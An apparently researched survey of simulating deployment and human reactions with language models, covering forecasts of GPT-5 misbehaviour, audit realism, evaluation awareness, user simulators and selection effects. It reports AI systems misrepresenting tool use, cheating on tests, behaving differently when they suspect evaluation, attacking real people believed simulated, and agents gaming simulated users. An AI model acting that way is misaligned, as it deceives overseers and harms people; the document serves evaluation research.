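The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tools. After each release, the researchers applied the same checks to real traffic.

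The researchers compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour and covers only prohibited content. In 13 cases, the rate of prohibited content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the usual test did so in 7 (54%). In three of its six misses, the usual test had found no failures in either model and so predicted no change. The researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the outcomes in only four of the 13 cases, those involving GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right.

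The simulation also estimates the size of each rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be estimated as 15 or about 7.

A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Where the rate of misbehavior changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation beat the simpler forecast in 8 of 11 categories. The simulation seems most useful in categories where the rate has changed, but developers can't know in advance which ones those will be.

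### The largest miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but observed 35.2. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the rate more than tripled, while a developer who trusted the forecast would have expected it to fall by about 85%.

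To find out why forecasts fail, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release. This separates two sources of error. Let F be the forecast, which uses conversations from the previous release, S the simulated rate with conversations from GPT-5.4's own release, and P the real rate. Then

P / F = (S / F) × (P / S)

S/F measures the effect of the mix of conversations, because the model and the simulated environment are the same in both. P/S measures the effect of the environment. For calculator hacking, P/F is about 21. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 here.

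The researchers suspect that most of the environment error arose because they generated replies with different software from the software that served ChatGPT's users, rather than because the browser was unrealistic. They have since fixed the software mismatch. The environment affected some behaviours far more than others. For help with violent crime, the forecast and the real rate were both 15.9 per 100,000. A low median error therefore gives little assurance about any particular behaviour.

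Developers can look for this kind of fault before a release by simulating the current model on its own recent conversations and comparing the results with its known rates. If the two differ, the environment needs work.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Williams and colleagues also tried the harder case of coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the harms they wanted to forecast, such as leaked data or damaged files, so they had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools for the newer GPT-5.5. They used about 120,000 records of agents' work for OpenAI employees, all from cases where they still had the complete code.

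They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the record of what happened in the original session
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to online services

A separate judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then received a real and a simulated version of the same work in random order and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four kinds of help. Random guessing would pick the simulated version 50% of the time.

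This result shows how realistic the simulation can become when developers have unusually complete records, but it is weaker evidence about prediction. In a more relevant check, GPT-5.4 misbehaved with simulated tools at rates that OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars" of its real ones. However, the old records in that check came from GPT-5.4 itself. A new model may take a different route through a task, and the original session then gives the simulator less useful information.

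### Why passing as real is not enough

Suppose the payment service would refuse a refund because the shop has reached its daily limit. A simulator that replies "refund issued" with a convincing reference number would seem real but mislead the agent. A crude "limit reached" message would be more useful, even if it looked fake, because it would lead the agent to the right next step. Judging realism tests only plausibility, the lowest level of validation, and a judge who doesn't know about the limit can't assess anything higher.

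Realism is worth measuring because an AI system that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured the realism of audits run with Petri, a program in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays both the user and the tools. A judge compares the record of an audit with real records, one at a time, and picks the more realistic record in each pair. The realism win rate is the fraction of comparisons in which the judge picks the audit.

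They ran 50 audits in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to make code pass an impossible test without altering the test. When the auditor had to invent everything, the win rate was 4.6%. With real system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), tool definitions and code, it rose to 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating didn't change significantly in the more realistic audits. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more, but the margin of error was wide.

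Sonnet 4.5 may have behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test. It is also possible that the audits were not realistic enough to make a difference, since even at 32.8%, the judge identified the audit in about two-thirds of pairs. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behaviour only when they are at least 99% sure which situation they are in.

In some scenarios, the task itself reveals that it is a test. In an audit where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% even with real prompts, tools and code. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real material raised it only to 19.3%. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that this may be unavoidable. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do,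 so a model could reasonably suspect a test.

The win rate is also sensitive to how the judging is set up. In experiments from spring 2026, Menon found that judges were more likely to pick an audit as realistic when it came second in the pair. The order changed the win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and by 7 to 9 with the more capable Opus 4.5. When the same judges rated each record separately, every audit scored below every real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%. But when they compared pairs, with the order balanced, the audits won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet and 4% to 7% with Opus. The experiments used only ten audits and ten real conversations.

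Balancing the order of the records doesn't fully remove the effect of position bias. Suppose a judge automatically picks the second record in 40% of pairs and always spots the audit in the rest. The audit would still have a win rate of 20%, even though it never fooled the judge. OpenAI's 49.5% should be read with the same caution, because a judge that chose only by position would score 50% however poor the simulation was.

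Later work did find that behaviour changed in more realistic audits. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the auditor drafts several versions of each step, and a copy of the model under test criticises them and picks the one that looks most like real use. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Concerning behaviour increased in three of the four models but decreased in GPT-5.5.

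However, the method also made the harmful requests in the audits subtler and more gradual. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour had consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator about obvious wrongdoing when there was nobody else to tell. The more realistic audits no longer created that situation, so the change in behaviour doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would react to it if the model believed it was real.

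### When the AI system recognises the simulation

Replaying real conversations largely avoids the usual clues that a model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests.

If recognition changes behaviour, it biases the measured rate. Let a be the share of simulated runs that the system recognises, u₁ its rate of unsafe behaviour in those runs and u₀ its rate in the others. The simulation measures

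a u₁ + (1 − a) u₀

but developers want to know u₀, assuming that the system treats real use as real. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests language models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. If it recognised 20% of runs, the measured rate would be 36%, only three points too low. If it recognised all of them, the measured rate would be 24%.

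This calculation assumes that recognition caused the difference, but the most obvious tests may also be the ones where the danger is easiest to see. Recognizing a test can also make a model less cautious. In one *SayDo* run, the model suspected a test, guessed that it was supposed to pour a liquid, and poured it, though it had considered refusing.

Other evidence is also mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites studies in which awareness of a test changed models' behaviour, though the direction of the change varied between models. It also cites a study in which adding or removing statements of awareness had little or no effect. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the recorded rate of recognition is likely to be too low.

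Models can also mistake reality for a simulation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, and stated that these people were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. The more of this information Mythos 5 had, the more often it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 pieces, so asking a system what it would do is a poor substitute for simulating the situation.

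Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. When a system behaves well in a simulation it has recognised, developers learn little about how it will behave in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the system has recognised the simulation, partly because a system that attacks only simulated people is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real people for simulated ones.

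## Where the errors come from, and whether better models or more data remove them

The shop's simulator predicted that 4% of customers would complain about a voucher, but 12% did. Simulated people differ from real ones for several reasons, some of which make the predicted complaint rate too low and others too high. Whether a newer model or more customer data would help depends on which of these reasons apply.

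### Why more simulated customers don't help

Let p be the real complaint rate, q the rate the simulator tends towards, and n the number of simulated customers. The average squared error of the estimate is

(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n

Only the second part shrinks as n grows. For the shop, the typical error (the square root of this sum) is 8.2 percentage points with 100 simulated customers and 8.0 with 100,000. Sending the voucher to 17 real customers would give about the same error.

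A larger simulation could lead to a worse decision. With 100 simulated customers, there is an 11% chance that seven or more complain, which is above the 6.7% threshold, so the shop makes the better choice, refunds, by luck. With 100,000, there is practically no chance that the simulated complaint rate exceeds the threshold by luck.

In Verasight's 2026 simulation of US opinion, Morris and colleagues found that increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Combining a GPT model with a Claude model also barely changed the error, which suggests that the two share many of their biases.

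### Gaps in the training text

A language model learns about people's reactions from text, so it should best predict the reactions that people have written about most. Verasight's results fit this. Its simulation did well on Donald Trump's approval, on which pollsters have published thousands of results, but was off by 11.0 points on a choice between tax cuts and social spending and by 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, DC. Trump's approval may also be easier to predict because party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variation in it.

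This kind of error can make predictions too high or too low. Much of the available text about late deliveries probably comes from people angry enough to post a review, which would make predicted complaints too high. The shop's prediction was too low, so something else must have outweighed this effect.

### Training to be a helpful assistant

Developers train a chatbot's base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and be helpful. Post-training rewards patience and cooperation, which an annoyed customer may not show.

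Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested how easily a simulated user gives up on a request. In 2,000 conversations, the user asked a factual question, such as who sang a particular song. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and suggested talking about something else. GPT-4o, playing the user, kept to its question 71% of the time. The researchers didn't measure how often people would. But if a simulated customer is this easy to divert, it will probably accept a voucher too readily when it wanted a refund, and predicted complaints will be too low.

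GPT-4o is a 2024 model, but a newer one has a related problem. *MIMESIS* (2026) compares simulated users with people in 600 real chats. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) matched people's behaviour 96.0% of the time on persona, but only 72.5% on pacing and 69.5% on how they interact and release information.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence about the second stage. The researchers collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, people judged whether "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were real words. The researchers then measured how much probability base models and their post-trained versions gave to the participants' responses. The base model gave them more probability in almost every comparison.

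Training a model to follow instructions had a small average effect (d = 0.11), but it was consistent across three families of models. Here, d is the difference between two models divided by a measure of how much the results vary. Binz and colleagues also found that post-trained models answering too predictably couldn't be the only explanation.

### Answers that make a good impression

Language models, like people, often give survey answers that make them look good. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* summarises a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues, in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 gave more socially desirable answers when they inferred that they were being evaluated, and the effect was stronger in newer models.

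Those models are now old. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* provides a partial update. It gave three OpenAI models a personality questionnaire 20 times each. The table compares their average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, with those of people.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
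| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

GPT-5's questionnaire answers still describe someone kinder and calmer than the average person, and its conscientiousness score is further from the human average than GPT-3.5's was. The questionnaire doesn't show whether GPT-5's answers change when the prompt looks like an evaluation. A persona might also change these scores, but a simulated customer whose persona doesn't specify temperament will probably start out too forgiving.

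The same tendency makes unflattering views hard to simulate. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that even the best models of early 2025 often predicted people's scheming attitudes or belief in conspiracies less accurately than if they had assumed every answer was equally popular.

### Too rational and too well informed

Hu and colleagues also cite work by Ryan Liu and others, who found that language models predict people will act more rationally than they do. A customer who weighed only the time and money involved would rarely spend 20 minutes complaining about a £2 voucher, but an angry one might. A simulator with this bias will therefore tend to predict too few complaints. It may also predict that nearly everyone will use the voucher, when many real customers will forget.

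If models err by being too rational, letting them reason before they answer might make the errors worse. Hu and colleagues tested this on four models, using a score on which 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than treating all answers as equally likely. With reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 and GPT-4.1's from 34.6 to 33.1, while the other two models improved slightly. In the transcripts that Binz and colleagues collected, models trained to reason were further from their base models (d = 0.14) than models trained to follow instructions. Neither effect is large. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that groups of language models are more cooperative than groups of people, and that their members are more alike.

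Simulated people also draw on knowledge that real people lack. Naous and colleagues tested this with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. A model playing the user asked each question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. Someone who needed to ask couldn't supply it. GPT-4o tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini about 20%.

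Li and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their 2026 tests of privacy behaviour, in which larger models often did worse than smaller ones. They refer to the "hyper-accuracy distortion", a term from the 2022 study that re-ran four classic experiments on language models. The effect could go either way for the shop, because a simulated customer who understands the voucher's terms won't complain out of confusion, but one who knows consumer law may insist on a refund.

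### Stereotypes in place of missing details

A persona leaves out most of what makes up a person, and the model fills the gaps with traits that its training text associates with the details it is given. The mega-study of digital twins found this kind of stereotyping in GPT-4.1, and *SimBench* shows how much it can lower a model's scores. Hu and colleagues asked models to predict the answers of one group, such as people of a certain age, and compared the scores with those for the whole population on the same questions. Scores fell by 1.2 points for groups based on gender and 9.9 for groups based on religious practice. They had picked questions on which groups differ, so the fall would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

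Developers sometimes ask a language model to write more detailed personas. If the shop's records say only "woman, 67, retired teacher", the model might add that she is patient and enjoys gardening. The simulated customer then reacts patiently to the late parcel, although nothing in the records suggested that she would. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites a 2025 paper, *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, which found that bias grows as personas include more model-written detail. The extra detail also makes a simulated customer seem more like an individual, so the shop may trust it more even though it is less accurate.

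### Nothing at stake

A simulated customer hasn't paid for anything, doesn't get tired and doesn't need a delivery to arrive in time for a birthday. No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of these differences, for instance by varying the amount at stake for both people and their simulated versions.

The closest evidence on whether stakes affect accuracy is that models in *SimBench* predicted people's opinions better than their choices, such as which of two gambles to take. But Hu and colleagues describe these choices as hypothetical, so people had little at stake in either case, and something other than stakes must explain at least part of the gap.

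The evidence on fatigue is better. Naous and colleagues tested whether simulated users ended conversations where real users had. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises stopping too early as well as too late, GPT-4o scored 1.4 and GPT-4o-mini 15.3. An agent serving simulated customers who almost never leave gets extra chances to fix its mistakes, so its success rate in simulation will be too high. Simulation could also overstate the number of complaints, making the agent look worse than it is, because real customers who give up halfway through a complaint form never submit it.

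Some of these causes raise a prediction and others lower it, so removing one can make the prediction worse. Suppose the true complaint rate is 12%, angry reviews in the training text raise the predicted rate by 3 points, and excessive patience lowers it by 11. The prediction is then 12 + 3 − 11 = 4%. If the shop corrects only for the reviews, the prediction falls to 1%.

### Bigger and newer models

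*SimBench* offers the clearest test of whether bigger models help. It combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries, and 45 models had to predict what percentage of people chose each answer. The score is

100 × (1 − model's error / error of treating all answers as equally likely)

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Scores rose with size among the post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, from −12.0 with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) to 23.8 with 32 billion and 27.6 with 72 billion. The last increase added less than four points, so approaching 100 through size alone would take a lot of computing power.

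A high score may still not be good enough for the shop. Treating "complain" and "don't complain" as equally likely is off by 38 points when 12% complain, while the shop's prediction of 4% is off by 8. Its score on that one question would be about 79, nearly twice the best model's average, and the shop would still choose the wrong option. (*SimBench* itself averages the baseline error over each dataset, so its score would differ somewhat.)

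Hu and colleagues found that post-training helps when people largely agree and hurts when opinion is divided. They measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally popular. The benefit disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 24% to 76% when there are two possible answers. A 12% complaint rate falls in the range where post-training usually helps, but customers' preference between a voucher and a refund might not.

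This seems to conflict with the finding by Binz and colleagues that post-training almost always hurts. The tasks probably explain the difference. *SimBench* describes a population and asks for percentages, so a model has to follow instructions. Binz and colleagues used transcripts that a model only has to continue, which is what base models learn to do. Hu and colleagues also obtained predictions differently for the two kinds of model, asking post-trained models to state percentages but reading base models' probabilities directly.

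Binz and colleagues found that Qwen's base models became more human-like with each generation, but the harm from instruction training also grew, from d = 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Developers mostly use post-trained models, so they may not get much of the improvement.

There is less evidence that larger models help in tests of behaviour in particular settings. In the privacy tests, OpenAI's smaller models averaged 60.3 points and its larger ones 56.5, while GPT-5 models scored only about 3 points higher than GPT-4.1 models. On the User-Sim Index in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, GPT-5.1 scored only 1.4 points more than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

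### Training on people's choices

If post-training causes some of the errors, training a model on human behaviour might reduce them. Binz and others (*Nature*, 2025) tried this with Centaur. They trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

Binz and colleagues retested Centaur in 2026 on tasks that weren't in its training data. It predicted people's responses better than the base model, with an average effect of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. This shows that further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. However, the team that ran the test included Centaur's developers, and the test used the same general kind of experiment as the training.

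*SimBench* was a harder test because it also covers surveys and moral dilemmas. Centaur scored 8.5, which was better than its base model but only about half the ordinary post-trained Llama's 16.6. Hu and colleagues think Centaur's training keeps the variety in people's answers, while ordinary post-training makes the model better at following the question.

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, criticise how Centaur's developers measured its success. The developers scored the model on the probability it gave to the exact response a person made, regardless of what the response meant. This matters little when someone presses one of two keys, but it matters more when a customer could express the same complaint in many ways.

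### Training on people's messages

Naous and colleagues trained a model called UserLM to imitate what users write, starting with 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM learned to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, or to end the conversation where the real user had stopped.

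The 8-billion-parameter version corrected much of the assistant-like behaviour. It kept to its original request 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, and tried to answer its own questions only 6% of the time. Its score for ending conversations rose to 63.5. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from a post-trained one.

The researchers then had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 maths and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, but nobody ran the same tasks with people. UserLM also added demands that weren't in the original task in 43.8% of cases, such as forbidding a standard programming function. Real users do this too, but if UserLM does it more often, its tests make the assistant look worse than it is.

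*MIMESIS* reports more recent progress with the same idea. Its trained simulator matched people's behaviour 94.0% of the time overall, compared with 80.6% for Claude Opus 5, with the largest gains in pacing and the release of information. The simulator's own developers ran this test, and it measured how users behave in chats, not whether they would accept a voucher.

Wu and colleagues found that training a model to imitate people's messages can be a poor way to predict their views. They tested models on six collections of real text, including comments on news videos, book reviews and emails. A language model judged how well each simulated response matched the main points of the real one. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.5% before training and 6.5% after it was trained to imitate people's responses word for word. The trained model reproduced people's tone well but often took the opposite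 side.

Their own method, HumanLM, trains the model to work out what the person feels and wants before writing a response. During training, the model proposes descriptions such as "disagrees with the policy" or "feels sorry for the victims". A second language model compares these with the person's real response, and more accurate descriptions earn a higher reward.

It scored 13.2%, the best result in the study but still low. It is hard to judge how low, because the researchers didn't measure how well people would match their own responses on a second attempt. They also asked 111 people to respond to an online post and then compare their response with three simulated ones. Participants judged HumanLM's response the most similar in 41.4% of cases, and the untrained model's in 30.6%. For a shop that wants to know whether customers will accept a voucher, this approach seems more promising than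 copying how customers write.

### More data about each person

Kinzinger and Hartmann tested how much personal data a digital twin needs. They used a large German household survey covering work, health, housing and many other subjects. For each of 500 people, they gave a language model up to 766 of the person's answers and asked it to predict 183 others. They tried three open models, five amounts of data and several ways of presenting it, and collected about 2.1 million model responses.

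More data helped, especially in telling people apart. Average accuracy rose by 5.2 percentage points when the twins had the full set of answers rather than only basic demographics, and the correlation between twins and people rose by 0.22. The best correlation was 0.59, about three times the mega-study's 0.20. Most of the gain came from the middle half of the additional answers, and the last quarter raised the average correlation by less than 0.01.

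The order in which they added questions didn't matter much. They had expected the questions on which people differ most to be especially useful, but a random selection did about as well. They didn't test whether questions related to the one being predicted would help more.

The way participants' answers were presented also affected accuracy. One participant had chosen the lowest of six options when asked whether she gets annoyed if others take her attention away. The model summarizing her answers wrote only that she doesn't get annoyed. Using the original questions and answers instead of summaries raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points for two of the three models and by less than 1 point for the third. The shop should therefore keep a customer's actual complaints in the persona if the longer prompt is practical.

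Kinzinger and Hartmann think their twins did better than those in the mega-study because each added answer revealed more about the person. Their test may also have been easier, because they split the survey at random and a twin could be predicting the answer to one housing question after reading the answers to several others. The shop would be predicting a reaction to something new. Binz and colleagues found that giving models the age, education and questionnaire results of people in psychology experiments made almost no difference to predictions of what those people did (d between −0.02 and 0.02).

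Morris and colleagues also had mixed results. In an earlier Verasight study, they added people's voting records and views on tariffs, asked the model to reason step by step, and tried GPT-5. Predictions of how people would vote for Congress improved, but predictions of Trump's approval got worse. In the 2026 study, giving the simulated people a briefing on current news made predictions worse on most questions. The simulated people treated the briefing's estimate of national opinion as an instruction for how to answer, so their answers became too alike.

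Step-by-step reasoning did reduce the average error in 2026, from about 8.0 points to 6.7. It also made Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins slightly better at telling people apart, though not more accurate overall. Reasoning may help a model keep track of which person it is simulating, even if it doesn't help it imitate snap decisions.

The real interviews behind Verasight's best simulation would cost $65,000 to $70,000 on its own panel. That might be good value for a company with hundreds of questions, but the shop could refund everyone for £40,000.

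### Which errors remain

Predictions have improved most clearly where researchers trained a model on data close to what it had to predict, or supplied it with such data. Trained user simulators end conversations and reveal information much more like people do. Digital twins given hundreds of survey answers differ from one another more realistically on related questions. Verasight cut its error on highly polarised political questions by about 60% compared with its first attempts.

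The errors most likely to affect the shop have been more persistent. As of 2026, prompted general-purpose models still interact too much like assistants, and GPT-5's answers about itself are still more agreeable than most people's. Predictions also remain poor on subjects with little published data, which probably include the shop's own customers. A newer model may therefore still predict too few complaints, although its training text or knowledge of consumer law could lead it to predict more.

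Some causes have not been tested well on current models. Researchers need to use 2026 models to repeat the experiments on suspected evaluation and model-written personas. Stakes and waiting time still need a first proper experiment. The shop could do part of it by comparing simulated and real reactions to parcels of different values and delays of different lengths.

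## What happens when actions are chosen by their simulated reactions

The shop's agent could write 20 versions of its apology, try each on simulated customers and send the one that annoys them least. The simulator has to be more reliable for this than for describing reactions, because the version with the best predicted reactions may be the one the simulator is most wrong about.

### Choosing a message with a simulated audience

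*Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (Liu, Yen and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of the method and the best known. It covered eight situations, such as an airline facing the press after a crash, a barista talking to a customer and a student writing a dating profile. GPT-4 did every step. It produced four pieces of advice for each situation, one of them deliberately unorthodox, and wrote three messages for each piece and each pair of pieces, 30 in all. It then played the people who mattered, such as journalists and customers at a phone launch, and compared the messages two at a time. The message that won the most comparisons was the final choice.

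The researchers had 652 people in the UK rate the messages from 0 to 10 for how well they would serve the speaker's goal. The chosen messages averaged 6.44, compared with 5.50 for messages GPT-4 wrote directly and 5.89 for messages it wrote after reasoning. These averages count a bargaining situation twice, the second time without a piece of advice that the raters disliked. Counting only the original version gives 6.42, 5.60 and 5.88. The average across all 30 candidates was 5.72, so the advantage came from selecting among them rather than from the advice.

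In three of the eight situations, however, the chosen message did no better than a random candidate. For the dating profile, the simulated audience agreed with the raters on only 41% of pairs, and the chosen message scored 5.05, below the candidate average of 5.41.

The raters were also imagining themselves in these situations. Liu and colleagues ran one test on real behaviour, using 500 pairs of Reddit comments in which one comment had at least three times as many upvotes as the other. GPT-4 picked the more popular comment about 72% of the time when it played a Reddit user and about 71% when it just reasoned about the question, so simulating the audience barely improved its accuracy.

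### Tests with real readers and recipients

Later studies use the records of Upworthy, a news site that showed random groups of readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, used 188 of these tests with a clear winner to compare a panel of ten demographic personas with a prompt describing only a generic reader. The panel picked the winning headline 39% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 42% with GPT-4.1, while the generic reader picked it 55% and 62% of the time. Maiorano tested only one panel, on outcomes he had already examined, but the result gives reason not to assume that simulating a more detailed audience leads to better choices.

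Training on real clicks helps much more. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, asked models which of two Upworthy headlines readers had clicked more. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was right 53.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1%. After training on clicks from the site's earlier tests, Qwen3-8B reached 86.5%. Before that training, it favoured headlines phrased as questions, which got fewer clicks. The pairs all had a clear difference in clicks, so closer choices would be harder. In another of their tests, no model working from text alone predicted how long people watched videos much better than chance.

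*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on real recipients, a test at Meta that sent 50 versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million people. People wrote ten versions, and a language model wrote the other 40, guided by a scoring model. The scoring model was trained on the advertiser's past experiments and used no personas. The best AI-written version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human-written one, though part of that gap may exist because the AI had 40 attempts and people had ten. But the version the scoring model ranked first finished 43rd of 50, and the actual winner was only 19th in the scoring model's ranking.

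Lee and colleagues conclude that such a scorer should be used to make a shortlist, and a live test to choose from it. The scorer's top 30 included five of the six versions that beat the best human-written email. But 30 versions picked at random would include at least five of the six about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the scorer makes good shortlists. The scorer may have been more useful earlier, when it guided the writing, but the experiment can't test this because it included no AI-written emails produced without the scorer.

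### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose the shop's 20 wordings are equally good, and 12% of customers would complain whichever one they received. The simulator is right on average, but its error for each wording varies, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the lowest of the 20 predictions will be about 1.87 standard deviations below the truth. The wording with the lowest prediction therefore looks 1.87 × 5, or about 9 points, better than it is. The shop expects 2.7% of customers to complain, below the 6.7% at which refunds become cheaper, so it sends vouchers, and 12% of customers complain.

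Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) covers how to correct for it. As with any systematic error, simulating more customers wouldn't help. Comparing more wordings makes it worse, and with 100 of them the figure of 1.87 rises to 2.51. But errors that all the wordings share don't affect which one wins. If 80% of the variance in the errors is shared, selection makes the winner look only about 4 points too good.

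Usually some wordings really are better. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true complaint rates, σ that of the simulator's errors, and m the expected maximum of the draws (1.87 for 20 wordings). The winner's predicted and real advantages over the average wording are, on average,

predicted: m √(τ² + σ²)

real: m τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

If τ is 2 points and σ is 5, the predicted advantage is 10.1 points and the real one is 1.4. The shop expects complaints to fall from 12% to 1.9%, but selection reduces them only to 10.6%. The shop could correct for this by multiplying the predicted advantage by τ²/(τ² + σ²), or 0.14, but it would need real reactions to estimate τ and σ.

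The errors may also be largest for the most unusual messages. In the bargaining situation, GPT-4 gave the unorthodox advice of offering to promote an artisan's work on social media in exchange for a discount. The simulated audience chose a message with this advice. Human raters scored messages with the advice 5.56 on average and messages without it 6.20. When Liu and colleagues removed the advice and chose again, the chosen message's score rose from 5.85 to 6.60.

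### Training an agent against simulated users

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries replies and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. When a simulator supplies the other side of the conversation, this selection repeats over thousands of conversations, and the agent can learn to depend on the simulator's errors. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that some simulated users go along with an agent's mistakes, so that the agent learns to win their approval instead of completing the task.

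In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that people had sent to chatbots. The researchers then had 283 people compare the assistants.

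People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the original assistant 50.6% of the time, so the training had no detectable benefit, even though it raised the assistant's scores with its own simulated user. They preferred the assistant trained with the other simulated user, a model trained on people's messages, 58.1% of the time, with a margin of error of about 4 points. In automated tests, a larger role-playing model gave no clear improvement, while a larger version of the model trained on people's messages did.

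Training for too long can also make an agent worse. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained two agents to serve customers simulated by DeepSeek-V3.2. One trained with customers whose replies were highly predictable, the other with customers whose replies varied more. The first agent scored higher in training. In a retail test, its score stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customers, but when GPT-4.1 did, its score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The second agent's score held up with both models and eventually overtook the first agent's.

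The researchers suggest that the first agent had learned phrases that drew hints or favourable answers from one simulator. Their test shows that an agent can become too specialised in one simulated customer, but not how it would do with real ones. The same limit applies to *MIMESIS*, where agents trained with a purpose-built simulated user did better with nine unfamiliar users than agents trained with GPT-5.5, because all nine users were language models.

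### When one model both writes and judges

GPT-4 gave the advice, wrote the messages and played the audience in the 2023 experiment. Using one model for all three roles is convenient, but it may hide mistakes. If a model makes an offer because similar offers seem reasonable in its training text, it will probably rate the offer as reasonable when it plays the recipient.

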